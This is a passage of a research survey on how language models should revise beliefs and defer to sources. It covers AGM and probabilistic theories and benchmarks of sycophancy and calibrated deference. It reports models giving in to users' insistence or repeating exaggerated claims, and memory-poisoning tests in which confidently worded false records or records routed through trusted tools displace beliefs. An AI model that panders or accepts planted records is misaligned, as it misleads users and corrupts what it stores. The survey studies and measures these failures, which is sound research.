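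A low threshold also removes the conflict. Shear and Fitelson found that if a reasoner's beliefs are consistent and include everything that follows from them, evidence compatible with those beliefs can remove one only when the threshold is above about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. To see why, let W be the conjunction of all the reasoner's beliefs and E be some evidence compatible with W.

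1. If the reasoner already believes E, then W implies E. P(W|E) is then P(W)/P(E), which is at least P(W) and so at least t.
2. If it does not believe E, then P(E) is below t. P(W and E) must be above 1 − t, since otherwise the reasoner would believe that W and E are not both true, and would have to believe not-E.
3. In that second case P(W|E) is above (1 − t)/t, which is at least t whenever t² + t is no more than 1. The largest such t is 0.618.

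Every belief follows from W, so it is at least as probable as W and survives. With t at 0.85, the bound in step 3 is only 0.18, which easily allows the urn case. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) extends the result to AGM's last two postulates, so such a reasoner satisfies all eight at any threshold up to 0.618.

In the ferry example, a threshold of 0.61 would make the model agree with AGM after the second report and believe that the office is at pier 5. But a model with that threshold could state as fact many claims that it expects to be wrong almost four times in ten. That is a lot of error to accept in order to satisfy a postulate that gives a doubtful answer in the urn example.

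For a reasoner whose beliefs need not be closed under logic, 0.618 is instead a lower limit for the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and two claims each have a probability of 0.6, but the probability that both are true is only 0.2. Learning the first lowers the second to one third, so the reasoner switches to believing the second claim's negation just from learning something it already believed. Shear and Fitelson prove that this cannot happen when the threshold is above 0.618. If the threshold and both probabilities were 0.85, the second claim could fall no lower than 0.82, so the reasoner could lose its belief in the claim but would not come to believe the negation. Shear and Fitelson also note that Konstantin Genin has extended some of their results from ordinary conditioning to Jeffrey's rule.

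### Twenty ferries

Suppose twenty ferries each have an independent 0.9 chance of leaving from their usual pier. A model that believes any claim with a probability above a threshold of 0.85 will believe of each ferry that it will leave from its usual pier. It will also believe that at least one ferry will leave from a different pier, because the probability of that is 0.88. Together these beliefs are inconsistent, which AGM forbids. This is a version of the philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox.

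Shear and Fitelson accept this inconsistency. They cite Foley's argument that banning it would push people to believe only what is nearly certain. That argument is persuasive for a model that answers thousands of questions, since a model with a realistic view of its own error rate should expect some of its answers to be wrong. But the model then cannot chain many of its beliefs together in a deduction as if they were certain, and has to go back to the probabilities.

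The ferry example avoided this trouble because its numbers were convenient. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues show in *Minimal and Credibility-Limited Iterated Revision of Deductively Closed Lockean Belief Sets* that threshold beliefs are closed under logic only if each possibility the reasoner leaves open is more probable than all the ruled-out possibilities combined. After one report in the ferry example, the open possibilities had probabilities of 0.475 and 0.40, and the rest totalled 0.125. The condition gets harder to meet as the number of claims grows, because each possibility then has a smaller share of the probability.

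Flaminio and colleagues combine the standards in an operation that raises an accepted claim's probability to exactly the threshold and uses Jeffrey's rule for everything else. It refuses the claim if the resulting beliefs would not be closed. The operation satisfies most of the postulates for credibility-limited revision and can be repeated without difficulty, but it gives odd results for the ferry model. The model would go to 0.85 on H after any report, whether from the harbour master or a joker, and a second report would add nothing. Whether the model believes a source should not depend on how likely the office is to move with the ferry, but if the model gave that a 90% chance instead of 80%, it would have to refuse the report altogether, because "Ferry at pier 5, office elsewhere" would then have a probability of only 0.085, less than the 0.15 for pier 2.

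### Beliefs as answers to a question

Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, propose a theory between AGM and the bare threshold. A reasoner starts with the most probable answer to a question and keeps adding the next most probable, adding equally probable answers together, until their total probability reaches the threshold. It believes that the true answer is among them, and whatever follows from that and its evidence. Its beliefs about any one question are always consistent and closed, and each has a probability at or above the threshold.

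In the ferry example this gives the same beliefs as the threshold at all three stages, and with the twenty ferries it avoids the contradiction. When the model is asked which ferries have moved, it believes that at most three have, and it has no belief about any particular one. When it is asked only whether the seventh ferry has moved, it believes that it has not. This dependence on the question is less awkward for a language model than for a person, because a language model is usually answering a definite question. But an experimenter who asked both questions could mistake the difference for incoherence.

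The theory still lets compatible evidence remove a belief. Goodman and Salow defend this in *Belief revision normalized* with the example of a bag that holds either five red and five black balls or six red and four black. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. If the two possibilities start out equally likely and the threshold for belief is 0.85, ten red balls in a row raise the probability of the red-biased bag to 0.86, which is enough for belief. One black ball then lowers it to 0.83. AGM forbids giving up the belief, because a black ball is compatible with a red-biased bag. But a red ball multiplies the odds of bias by 1.2 and a black one by 0.8, so the tenth red ball and the black ball together leave slightly less evidence of bias than there was after nine red balls, when the reasoner was still undecided. This seems the strongest case against AGM's rule, because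 nearly all evidence about how often a source is right accumulates in the same way.

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory keeps AGM's rule by allowing belief only in claims that would stay probable given any evidence compatible with them. Goodman and Salow object that this allows too few beliefs. If someone will flip a coin until it lands heads, the only substantive belief the theory allows about the number of flips is that there will be exactly one.

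Their own theory also has a strange consequence. Suppose the question about a fair die has four possible answers (1 or 2, 3 or 4, 5, and 6) and the threshold is 0.65. The first two answers have a total probability of 0.67, so the reasoner believes that the result is at most 4. If it learns that the result is odd, three equally probable answers remain and it gives up the belief, although the belief's probability is still 0.67. The same happens if it learns that the result is even. This violates Anticipation, the intuitive principle that nobody should hold a belief they are bound to give up. *Belief revision revised* (Pearson 2025) offers a counterexample to that principle, so specialists do not agree that the violation counts against the theory.

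### Claims with a probability of zero

Conditioning is undefined when the evidence E has probability zero, because P(X|E) equals P(X and E) divided by P(E). A model that conditioned on H itself would give "pier 2" a probability of zero. If the harbour office later moved the ferry back, the model could not condition on the news. An AGM reasoner could still revise its beliefs to accept the news, because of the consistency postulate.

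Goodman and Salow reply that the situation never arises, because a reasoner learns only truths, and truths cannot contradict one another. On this view, the model learned that a source named pier 5, and later that the office named pier 2, and both can be true. Source-reliability models treat reports this way, so an AI model that uses one has no need to restore a claim it has ruled out. But a developer can build a system that records a web page's claim as an established fact, and that system needs some way to restore claims it has ruled out.

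One repair is to use Popper functions, which take conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them by division, so P(X|E) can have a value even when P(E) is zero. Shear and Fitelson point out that the part of a Popper function that deals with certainties is equivalent to AGM revision. The repair therefore brings AGM's ranking of worlds into probability theory, and we still have to explain where that ranking comes from.

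Probabilities of exactly zero are rare in a language model, because its output layer gives every possible next token some probability. Tiny priors are more common, and they slow updating without preventing it. Ten independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, raise the probability of a claim from one in a billion to 0.78. If the prior was well founded, the model should need that much evidence.

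### Ranking theory

Huber (2013), in *Belief Revision II*, presents ranking theory as a solution to AGM's trouble with repeated revision. Wolfgang Spohn introduced the theory in 1988. It gives each possible world a whole number for how surprising that world would be, with at least one world at 0, and the reasoner believes whatever is true in all the worlds at 0. Goldszmidt and Pearl interpret the ranks as orders of magnitude of probability, so each step up in rank lowers a world's probability by roughly the same factor.

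In the ferry example we can round each world's probability to the nearest power of ten, and treat a report with a likelihood ratio of 9 as having strength 1. The report lowers the rank of every pier 5 world by 1. If that takes a world below 0, the reasoner raises all the ranks equally until the lowest is 0 again.

| Ferry | Ticket office | Before | After one report | After two reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
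| Pier 2 | Elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pier 5 | Pier 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pier 2 | Pier 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pier 5 | Elsewhere | 2 | 1 | 1 |

After one report the model is undecided about the pier, as it was with the threshold. After two it believes that the ferry and the office are both at pier 5, as AGM requires. Evidence accumulates as it does in a source-reliability model, while beliefs stay consistent and logically closed as in AGM. Two equally strong reports of "pier 2" would restore the original ranks, whereas under AGM with the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, a single contrary message from anyone would restore the original beliefs.

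Any lost belief can be recovered as long as every report has finite strength. An infinitely strong report amounts to ordinary conditioning and permanently removes the worlds it contradicts. Goldszmidt and Pearl also calculate the ranks from a list of if-then rules, such as "birds normally fly", each with its own strength, so nobody has to rank an astronomical number of worlds one by one.

Because ranking theory rounds probabilities, small doubts never add up, as Goldszmidt and Pearl acknowledge. The model believes that the office is at pier 5 even though the probability is only 0.725. It would also believe that none of the twenty ferries has moved, which has a probability of 0.12. Ranking theory is therefore good for storing firm beliefs but poor for deciding how far a model should update, which often means moving from 0.1 to 0.5.

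### Overwriting or weighing?

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) compares two of these policies in a memory for AI agents, a store of facts that a language model can consult in later sessions. When a memory receives several conflicting records of one attribute, such as a person's employer, it can overwrite the old value with the latest, as plain AGM requires for a single attribute. It can also keep a probability for each value and update it by Bayes's rule, weighting each record by its reliability, or it can count which value is most frequent.

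Singh first compared these methods on artificial sequences of records, without a language model. When the records came with varying reliabilities, weighting scored 100, overwriting 74.3 and counting 48.2.

The test strongly favours weighting, the winner, because the reliabilities that Singh supplied reflected how trustworthy each record was. Overwriting and counting did not use that information. A credibility-limited reasoner that did might have rejected many of the bad records and beaten plain overwriting. When every record was assigned the same reliability, weighting scored 67.1, below overwriting's 73.5. Bayes's rule then provides no way to distinguish good records from bad ones, and its results drift toward whatever is recent or repeated.

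Weighting showed no advantage in ordinary conversation either. Singh tested overwriting in place of the Bayesian update on 385 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. The score given by a language model judge rose slightly, from 69.6 to 72.5, and a stricter measure of word overlap hardly changed. Most of the questions are about facts that someone stated once or that changed once, so the latest value is usually right.

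Singh then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimate each statement's reliability from its wording. "Confirmed" raised the estimate and "I think" lowered it. The table gives the percentage of current values that each method got right in 60 invented scenarios. The last column is for a language model that read all the statements in order.

| Kind of scenario | Weighting | Overwriting | Counting | Language model |
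|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value, some false statements | 100 | 42 | 100 | 75 |
| Reliable and unreliable statements conflict | 100 | 25 | 0 | 83 |
| Value changes cleanly | 100 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Value changed recently | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Truth hedged, falsehood confident | 0 | 42 | 50 | 17 |

Singh included the last row as a guard against a rigged test and left it out of the headline averages, which were 100 for weighting and 90 for the language model. Over all five rows, the averages are 80 and 75. Singh wrote the first four rows so that confident wording accompanied true statements.

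Overwriting did best where the world had changed, which AGM revision is not meant for. Eva and colleagues explain that revision is for new information about an unchanging world, and that logicians use a separate operation, called update, when the world changes. Suppose someone knows that either a book or a magazine is on the floor, and the other is on the table. If they learn that the book was on the floor all along, they should conclude that the magazine is on the table. If somebody has just put the book on the floor, they should conclude nothing new about where the magazine is. "The ferry now leaves from pier 5" reports a change, so a model also has to judge whether an old record was wrong or is now out of date.

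Wording is also easy to fake. When Singh phrased false records confidently, they received an average reliability of 0.96. To prevent this, Singh capped each record's reliability at a level set by the channel it came through. With a cap of 0.2 on web content, 50 false records never displaced a belief that rested on four trusted ones, but they always did under the other methods. The cap works because, when there are only two possible values, reports from a source that is right half the time or less never favour what they assert, however many there are.

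The cap also blocked true corrections. When they arrived through a channel capped at 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. False records that passed through a trusted tool got the tool's higher cap, and the attack succeeded every time. Singh assigned each channel's trust level by hand, and the attack also succeeded every time when false records got the same trust as true ones. The protection came from those trust levels, which Bayes's rule takes as given.

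## How can calibrated deference be measured?

Singh's weighting method worked because someone had set a trust level for each channel in advance. Measuring calibrated deference also requires a figure for the source's reliability, and the easiest way to get one is to state it in the prompt. A model shows calibrated deference if it moves exactly to the probability that Bayes's rule gives from its own prior and the source's likelihood ratio. A ferry report from a source that is right 90% of the time should move a model with a prior of 0.1 to 0.5, and one with a prior of 0.3 to 0.79. The experimenter therefore has to measure each model's prior before grading its answer. A model with a badly calibrated prior can still pass, because the test covers only the size of the move.

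### Why not adopt the expert's opinion?

Philosophers have mostly studied a stronger kind of deference. According to Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, someone treats a weather forecaster as an expert if, on learning the forecaster's probabilities P′, they adopt them:

P(H | the forecaster has P′) = P′(H)

The rule needs a correction when the listener knows something the forecaster doesn't. In Elga's example, the listener knows that someone has seeded the clouds, but the forecaster doesn't and puts the chance of rain at 5%. The listener should adopt the probability the forecaster would give after hearing about the seeding. Elga calls a forecaster treated this way a guru.

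Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable, even to good forecasters. If one became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, we should conclude that the forecaster had gone mad. For partial deference, he proposes that when an adviser disagrees with you, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have assigned beforehand to being right if the two of you disagreed in those circumstances. In the earlier example, a model is 90% confident of its answer to a two-way question, and an adviser with 80% accuracy picks the other answer. If their mistakes are independent, then over 100 questions that the model answers with that confidence, they would disagree on 26, and the model would be right on 18 of those. The model should therefore now be 18/26, or 69%, confident, and Bayes's rule gives the same result.

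The circumstances can include how absurd the other answer looks. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one calculates $28 each while the other calculates $280, the first can reasonably stay confident, even if they are usually equally good at arithmetic.

Elga also argues against giving your own answer extra weight because it is yours. Suppose a model regards an adviser as its equal but gives its own answer a 70% chance of being right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, it would expect to have been right in about seventy and conclude that it was the better judge, without having checked any of the answers. The argument applies to Gemma 3 12B, which held on to answers it could see were its own.

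Complete deference runs into a different problem if the expert is modest, meaning unsure that its own opinions are the expert ones. A listener who supposes that the expert has particular opinions is sure which opinions are the expert's, but a modest expert isn't, so the listener can't match the expert on that question. One popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that its current opinions are the expert ones. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that this repair is too weak. For example, an expert might give a probability of 0.2 to whichever of two possibilities is true. Learning which opinions are the expert's reveals the true possibility, so the repaired rule counts the listener as deferring, even though anyone who bet as this expert advised would always lose.

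Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert if, for every decision, you expect to do at least as well by using the expert's probabilities as by using your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust, in which X is any quantity and t any number:

your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t

The ferry source doesn't deserve this kind of deference. It says "pier 5" as if the probability were 1, but with a prior of 0.1, only half of such statements are true. A model that let the source decide its bets would accept very bad odds on pier 5. The model should still raise its probability for pier 5 from 0.1 to 0.5, so a standard for prompts has to cover sources that deserve some weight but shouldn't control every decision.

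*Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020) defends full deference for people such as policymakers, who may know too little about a subject for their priors to matter. In Roussos's example, a weather app gives a 30% chance of a hurricane in London. Strict conditioning requires the reader to have a prior probability for the app reporting exactly 30%, which few people have. Roussos instead treats the report as fixing the reader's new probability, much as Jeffrey's rule does. This is reasonable if the app is calibrated. But a language model often already has a good deal of information about the question, and Roussos acknowledges that full deference can't settle a disagreement between two experts. Adding the experts' log-odds can, if their evidence is independent.

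### A protocol

The following test applies to questions with two possible answers:

1. Choose claims to which the model gives probabilities between about 0.05 and 0.95. Make some of them true and some false.
2. Ask fresh copies of the model for the probability of H, in several wordings, and average the log-odds.
3. Write a description of the source that states how often it is right when each answer is true.
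4. Give other copies this description but withhold the source's answer. Their probabilities should match those in step 2. If they don't, use these as the starting point instead.
5. Give further copies the description and the source's report, without any earlier answer from the model, and ask the same questions as in step 2.
6. Subtract the log-odds before the report from the log-odds after it, and divide by the log of the likelihood ratio.
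7. Repeat with reports for and against H and with several accuracies, including 50%.

The result in step 6 is 1 for a model that moves exactly as far as it should. For a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood ratio of 9, other final probabilities give these results:

| Final probability of H | Shift in log-odds | Shift divided by correct shift | Source accuracy that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.34 | 32% |
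| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 69% |
| 0.50 | 2.20 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.80 | 3.58 | 1.63 | 97% |
| 0.90 | 4.39 | 2 | 99% |

A model that ends at 0.8 has moved 1.63 times as far as it should, and one that ends at 0.2 has moved 0.37 times as far. If the source is a user and H is false, any ratio above 1 is factual sycophancy.

The wording in step 3 matters because a model could take "right 90% of the time" to mean that 90% of the source's "pier 5" reports are true, which would justify 0.9. Giving the source's record as counts removes the ambiguity: "Of 100 ferries that had moved, it reported 90 as moved. Of 100 that had not, it reported 10 as moved."

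For a source with 50% accuracy, the correct shift is zero, so the experimenter can't divide by it in step 6 and should report the raw shift instead. A model that goes from 0.1 to 0.25 after such a source asserts a claim has moved 1.10 in log-odds, as if the likelihood ratio were 3. A model that never updates gets this item right but scores zero on all the others.

An experimenter who tests several accuracies can plot the shifts against the logs of the likelihood ratios. A well-calibrated model gives a line through zero with a slope of 1. Kumaran and colleagues' three switching points for Gemma 3 12B, with its first answer hidden, roughly fit a line with a slope of 2.3 and an intercept of 1.3. So Gemma seems to have had two faults, which a single average would have combined. Contradictory advice no more accurate than a coin toss moved it as far as a likelihood ratio of 3.7 should, and as accuracy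 rose, its shifts grew with the log likelihood ratio more than twice as fast as they should have.

A model that moves twice as far as it should on half the claims and ignores the source on the rest still averages exactly 1, so the experimenter should publish the spread as well as the average. Noise in the prior also affects the result. When Jhang repeated a prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed by 2.3 percentage points on average, enough to change the result by about a tenth at a prior of 0.1. If the experimenter chooses claims because the model once put them at 0.1, some will be claims it usually rates higher, and these will seem to rise even without a report. Measuring the prior again after choosing the claims prevents this.

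### BASIL

The closest published measures come from Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*. They asked models to forecast how conversations would end, judge whether actions were moral, and judge whether actions were acceptable in a given country. In each task, the model estimated the probability of an outcome X after reading evidence E. In one condition the prompt contained no opinion, in another a named third party believed X, and in a third the user did.

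Their descriptive measure is the shift in log-odds between these conditions. The table gives the shift from no opinion to a third party's opinion, and the further shift when the same opinion came from the user. The last two rows are for versions of the smallest Llama that Atwell and colleagues trained to update more consistently.

| Model | Third party's opinion | Further shift for the user's |
|---|---|---|
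| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 |

The third-party condition is a good control because it separates the effect of an opinion from the effect of the user holding it. The further shift measures sycophancy only if the user and the third party are equally reliable, which is a fair assumption when the prompt describes neither. But the measure can't show how far the model should move in response to either of them. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 have similar values in the last column, yet the third party's opinion moved GPT-4o-mini four times as far. Without a stated reliability, we can't tell which model was closer to the right amount.

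The normative measure compares the model's final probability with one that Atwell and colleagues calculate by Bayes's rule. They ask the model for its prior probability of X, and for the probability of E if X is true and if X is false. The comparison tests whether the model is consistent with its own estimates. It doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it also works for moral questions. Even before anyone gave an opinion, the models were far from consistent, with root-mean-square errors of 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 45 for Mistral 7B. The error also depended on how the model was asked. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rose from 27 points to 50 when it had to say how many times out of ten it would call X true.

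This Bayesian target reflects E but not the opinion. It stays the same when a third party or the user endorses X, so the measure in effect gives every opinion a likelihood ratio of 1. That conflicts with Atwell and colleagues' own premise that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence.

It also makes one of their main findings less informative than it looks. They report that sycophancy increases error when a model has moved too far, and usually reduces it when the model has not moved far enough. The first result was guaranteed, because it covers only cases where the model was above the target and then moved higher. The second isn't guaranteed, because a model can overshoot, but a model below a fixed target will often get closer to it by moving up for any reason.

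To correct for miscalibrated priors, Atwell and colleagues adjust each prior to fit the true outcomes, then multiply the final odds by the same factor as the prior odds. Suppose a model moves from a prior of 0.2 to a final probability of 0.8, but its prior should have been 0.1. The factor is 4/9, which lowers the final probability to 0.64. This procedure reduced the average error, while adjusting the priors alone increased it. But multiplying both odds by the same factor leaves the shift in log-odds unchanged, and the odds of the Bayesian target are multiplied by that factor too, so the models are exactly as far from the target on the log-odds scale as before. The smaller error therefore doesn't mean that they weighed the evidence any better.

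Two fine-tuning methods reduced the error. BayesSFT trained Llama 3.2 1B on 600 of its own most consistent answers, and BayesDPO trained it to prefer the more consistent of two answers. BayesSFT also cut the further shift for the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a third party's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. The model now treated users and third parties almost alike, partly because it deferred more to third parties. When Atwell and colleagues averaged five answers per question, the total shift toward the user's view rose from 0.51 to 0.77 after BayesSFT and fell to 0.34 after BayesDPO.

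### The Pander Score

Chatbot users usually read prose rather than probabilities, so Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure how strongly a model's ordinary prose supports a claim. They wrote prompts about 349 claims, such as that daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious by a stated amount, and varied how much the user seemed to believe each one. Two other language models read each prompt and each response and estimated how much someone who wrote that text would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true.

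For each claim, Botas and colleagues fit a line to these estimates:

log-odds in the response = constant + β × log-odds in the prompt

The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means that the user's attitude makes no difference on average. If a user's apparent belief rises from 0.2 to 0.8, a model that would have expressed 0.5 expresses about 0.69 if its score is 28 and about 0.87 if its score is 70.

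The scores below are for leading models in August 2026. In conversational prompts, the user mostly wants an answer. In instructional prompts, the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where the truth of the claim matters, such as a doctor asking for a report that justifies sending a patient home.

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
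| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | not among the scores given in the main text |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models that Botas and colleagues tested had higher scores for instructions than for conversation. A model can do the task and still correct the premise. For example, when a user asked for a sign with an exaggerated health claim, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a figure that the research supports, while Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggeration.

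The ranking of models is more reliable than their scores. When a model from another company replaced the judges, no model that had clearly outscored another fell behind it. But every model's conversational score was 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, a gap as large as most of the scores.

The Pander Score also has a fixed target of zero. This suits the test's prompts, because Botas and colleagues chose claims about which users were unlikely to have private evidence and removed prompts that offered any. Zero would be the wrong target for a well-informed user. If the user's opinion rests on good evidence that the model lacks, and the model multiplies its odds by the user's, as Pettigrew and Weisberg recommend for equally informed people, the correct score is 100. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with rigid beliefs could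 do well on their test and still ignore new evidence. An experimenter could catch such a model by keeping their method of reading prose and adding sources with stated reliability, so that the correct movement is known.

### When nobody states the reliability

A model on the open web isn't told how often its sources are right, but an experimenter can control this by assembling the pages the model reads. Pham and Tran's benchmark, GRACE, pairs each question with four versions of the same set of facts: one that is correct, one that lacks a fact needed for the answer, one that has a wrong fact in its place, and one that contains both the correct and the wrong fact. The model's own knowledge is the same each time, so any change in its answer comes from the context.

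A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. If an answer has a probability q of being right, giving it earns 2q − 1 on average, so a model should answer only when q is above one half. Now let π be the share of contexts that are right. A method that takes no account of π scores along a straight line because it has one average score on right contexts, S₁, and another on wrong ones, S₀:

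S = π × S₁ + (1 − π) × S₀

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and the context is right with probability π. Always following the context then scores 2π − 1 on average, while always following a memory that is right 60% of the time scores 0.2 whatever π is. Someone who knows π can always get the higher of these two scores by using memory when π is below 0.6 and the context when π is above it. The best attainable score is therefore convex in π, because it is the maximum of two linear functions. A test at a single value of π can't distinguish a model that adapts from one whose fixed habit happens to suit that value, so the experimenter should test several values.

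The proof assumes that correct pages look the same in every setting, and that incorrect pages do too. An attacker who imitates reliable pages breaks this assumption.

The size of the disagreement between the model and a page doesn't show which is correct, because the usual measures of distance between two sets of probabilities are symmetric and give the same value either way. On GRACE, AdaCAD's measure of disagreement for Llama-3.1-8B was somewhat larger for wrong contexts than for right ones. But among wrong contexts it averaged 0.375 when the model knew the answer and 0.367 when it didn't, so it didn't indicate when the model's memory was worth keeping.

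Pham and Tran's own system asks the model what it knows before it answers, and estimates how reliable each of these statements is. A small classifier then gives each candidate answer a probability. Pham and Tran trained it on data where a quarter of the contexts were right, and a user can adjust it for other settings:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of π − log-odds of 0.25

If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.4 to an answer from the context and the user sets π to 0.75, the odds rise ninefold and the probability becomes 0.86. If the user instead sets π to 0.1, the probability falls to 0.18 and the system doesn't give that answer.

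With π set to the true share of correct contexts, the system using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B beat the best other method by 26 points when a tenth or a quarter of the contexts were correct, and by 21 when half were. The lead disappeared when nearly all were correct, since following the context is then the best policy. The comparison favours the system in that it received the true share, which the other methods had no way to use. Pham and Tran also developed the system on GRACE.

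Results on other datasets were mixed. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contain altered facts, the system with Llama-3.1-8B beat most other methods but scored −29, below the −10 of a method that ignores the documents and often declines to answer. The classifier gave its answers an average probability of 0.49, but only 18% were right. On housing-law questions, Qwen's answers from memory were wrong 60% of the time, and the system scored 2, while simply reading the context scored 11. An estimate of how often contexts are right helps only if the model can also estimate, at least roughly, when its own memory is right.

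GRACE's scoring also gives an answer the same score whether the model assigns it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. To measure calibrated deference on such material, an experimenter should also record the model's final probabilities and score them by their squared distance from the truth, separately for each value of π.

### Do developers' rules say whom to believe?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, uses a chain of command to settle conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction's authority level determines which one the model should follow. From highest to lowest, the levels are platform, developer, user, guidelines and untrusted text, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under an early version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models should treat instructions in quoted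 text, attachments and tool outputs as "information rather than instructions to follow".

This is a sensible defence against web pages that try to give a model orders, but authority is different from reliability. A user has more authority than a timetable tool, but the tool is more likely to be right about the ferry. Once a page counts as information, the model still has to decide how strong that information is, and it would obey the chain of command whether it gave the page a likelihood ratio of 1 or 100.

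Some guidance does concern claims. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced in August that a Model Spec update clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude says that earlier messages claiming to come from a different model may be accurate, because people can switch models during a conversation. That gives Claude a reason to believe something it might otherwise reject. A developer could go further and write that a search tool is right on 95% of timetable questions, which would give both the model and an experimenter a reliability figure to use.

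### The three standards compared

The table applies the four tests of a usable standard to each theory.

| Test | AGM revision | Jeffrey conditioning | Source-reliability models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone specify the inputs? | The new sentence, yes. The plausibility ranking is much harder | The conditional probabilities, yes. The new probability of H must come from elsewhere | Yes, if the prompt states the source's reliability. Otherwise someone must estimate it |
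| Is the target definite? | Only once the ranking is fixed | Yes for related claims such as K, but not for H | Yes for H, given the prior and the reliability |
| Does it penalise both stubbornness and gullibility? | It penalises refusal but not gullibility. Credibility-limited versions can penalise both if someone says which sentences are credible | Neither. A model can move H by any amount and pass | Both |
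| Does it judge by the support available at the time? | No. It has no term for the source | It judges how the change spreads, but not whether the change in H had support | Yes, but the answer depends on the initial trust in the source |

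## Can training make a model resist pressure and still accept evidence?

Source-reliability models supply a target probability that a developer could train a language model to reach. Much of the training against sycophancy has the simpler aim of making the model keep its answer when a user objects. That works only if users never know better than the model, because an objection from a reliable user is evidence.

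### The same objection as evidence and as pressure

In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) built a benchmark that tests resistance to pressure separately from acceptance of evidence. Each item has two possible answers that start out equally likely, and the prompt lists clues with stated likelihood ratios, so adding up the log-odds gives the correct probability. After the model answers, a user disagrees. In some versions the user merely insists, and in others the prompt states how reliable the user is. If the user is right half the time, the disagreement should not change the model's probability.

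Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 77% of cases when the user merely insisted, in 54% when the prompt described the user as no better than chance, and in 60% when it described the user as an expert. The right rate for an expert depends on how strong the clues were, but a gap of only six points between the last two suggests that the stated reliability hardly mattered. The 3B version changed its answer 92% of the time for both the chance-level user and the expert. Yet the models could weigh evidence. When the clues changed, the 7B model gave the right new answer 98% of the time, and its confidence was within about 0.02 of the correct probability.

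The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B kept its answer under pressure and how often it updated when it should have, with several attempts to correct it.

| Method | Resisted pressure | Updated on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Adding a fixed "anti-sycophancy" vector to its activations | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuning for resistance only | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Two-pass correction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
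| One-pass version | 0.73 | 0.97 |

After fine-tuning for resistance, the model resisted pressure perfectly, even kinds it had not seen in training, and would have got a perfect score on a test that measured only sycophancy. But it almost stopped updating on evidence, because the right response in every training example was to keep the answer.

The two-pass correction involves no training. The experimenters first run the model on the prompt with the pressure removed and all the evidence kept. They then run it on the full prompt, replacing the activations that carry its answer in four late layers with those from the first pass. They had located these activations by swapping activations between items. Those from an item with the opposite answer changed the model's decision 95% of the time, compared with 3% for an item with the same answer.

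The perfect score for resistance means less than it seems to, because a model counts as resisting if it gives the answer it would have given without pressure, and the method copies in that answer. Anyone who can write the pressure-free prompt could simply use the model's reply to it. Yang and Yeung call the result an upper bound and note that the method is harder to apply when pressure and evidence are entangled, as in "I've worked at this harbour for twenty years and you're wrong."

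The one-pass version uses a small trained module to adjust the activations directly, so it doesn't need the second prompt. Resistance rises from 0.28 to 0.73 with little effect on updating. This is the more useful result, although it is based on only 50 items.

The two-pass method also worked on ordinary multiple-choice questions, with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. It reduced the rate at which the models gave in to insistent pressure from between 58% and 90% to zero. When a reliable source corrected a wrong answer while the user pushed a different wrong one, Qwen accepted 84% of the corrections, up from 62%, and the other two models had smaller gains. Only about a third of these corrections included a worked solution, and the rest just attributed the right answer to a source.

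*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) has the model judge which words are pressure and which are relevant information, which avoids the need to write a second prompt. It then reduces the model's attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information. Compared with the best alternative, this lowered the rate of giving in by an average of 18.8 percentage points across five models and raised updating by an average of 5.5 points when pressure and contrary information came together. But the test doesn't vary how reliable the information is.

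### Resistance training on ordinary questions

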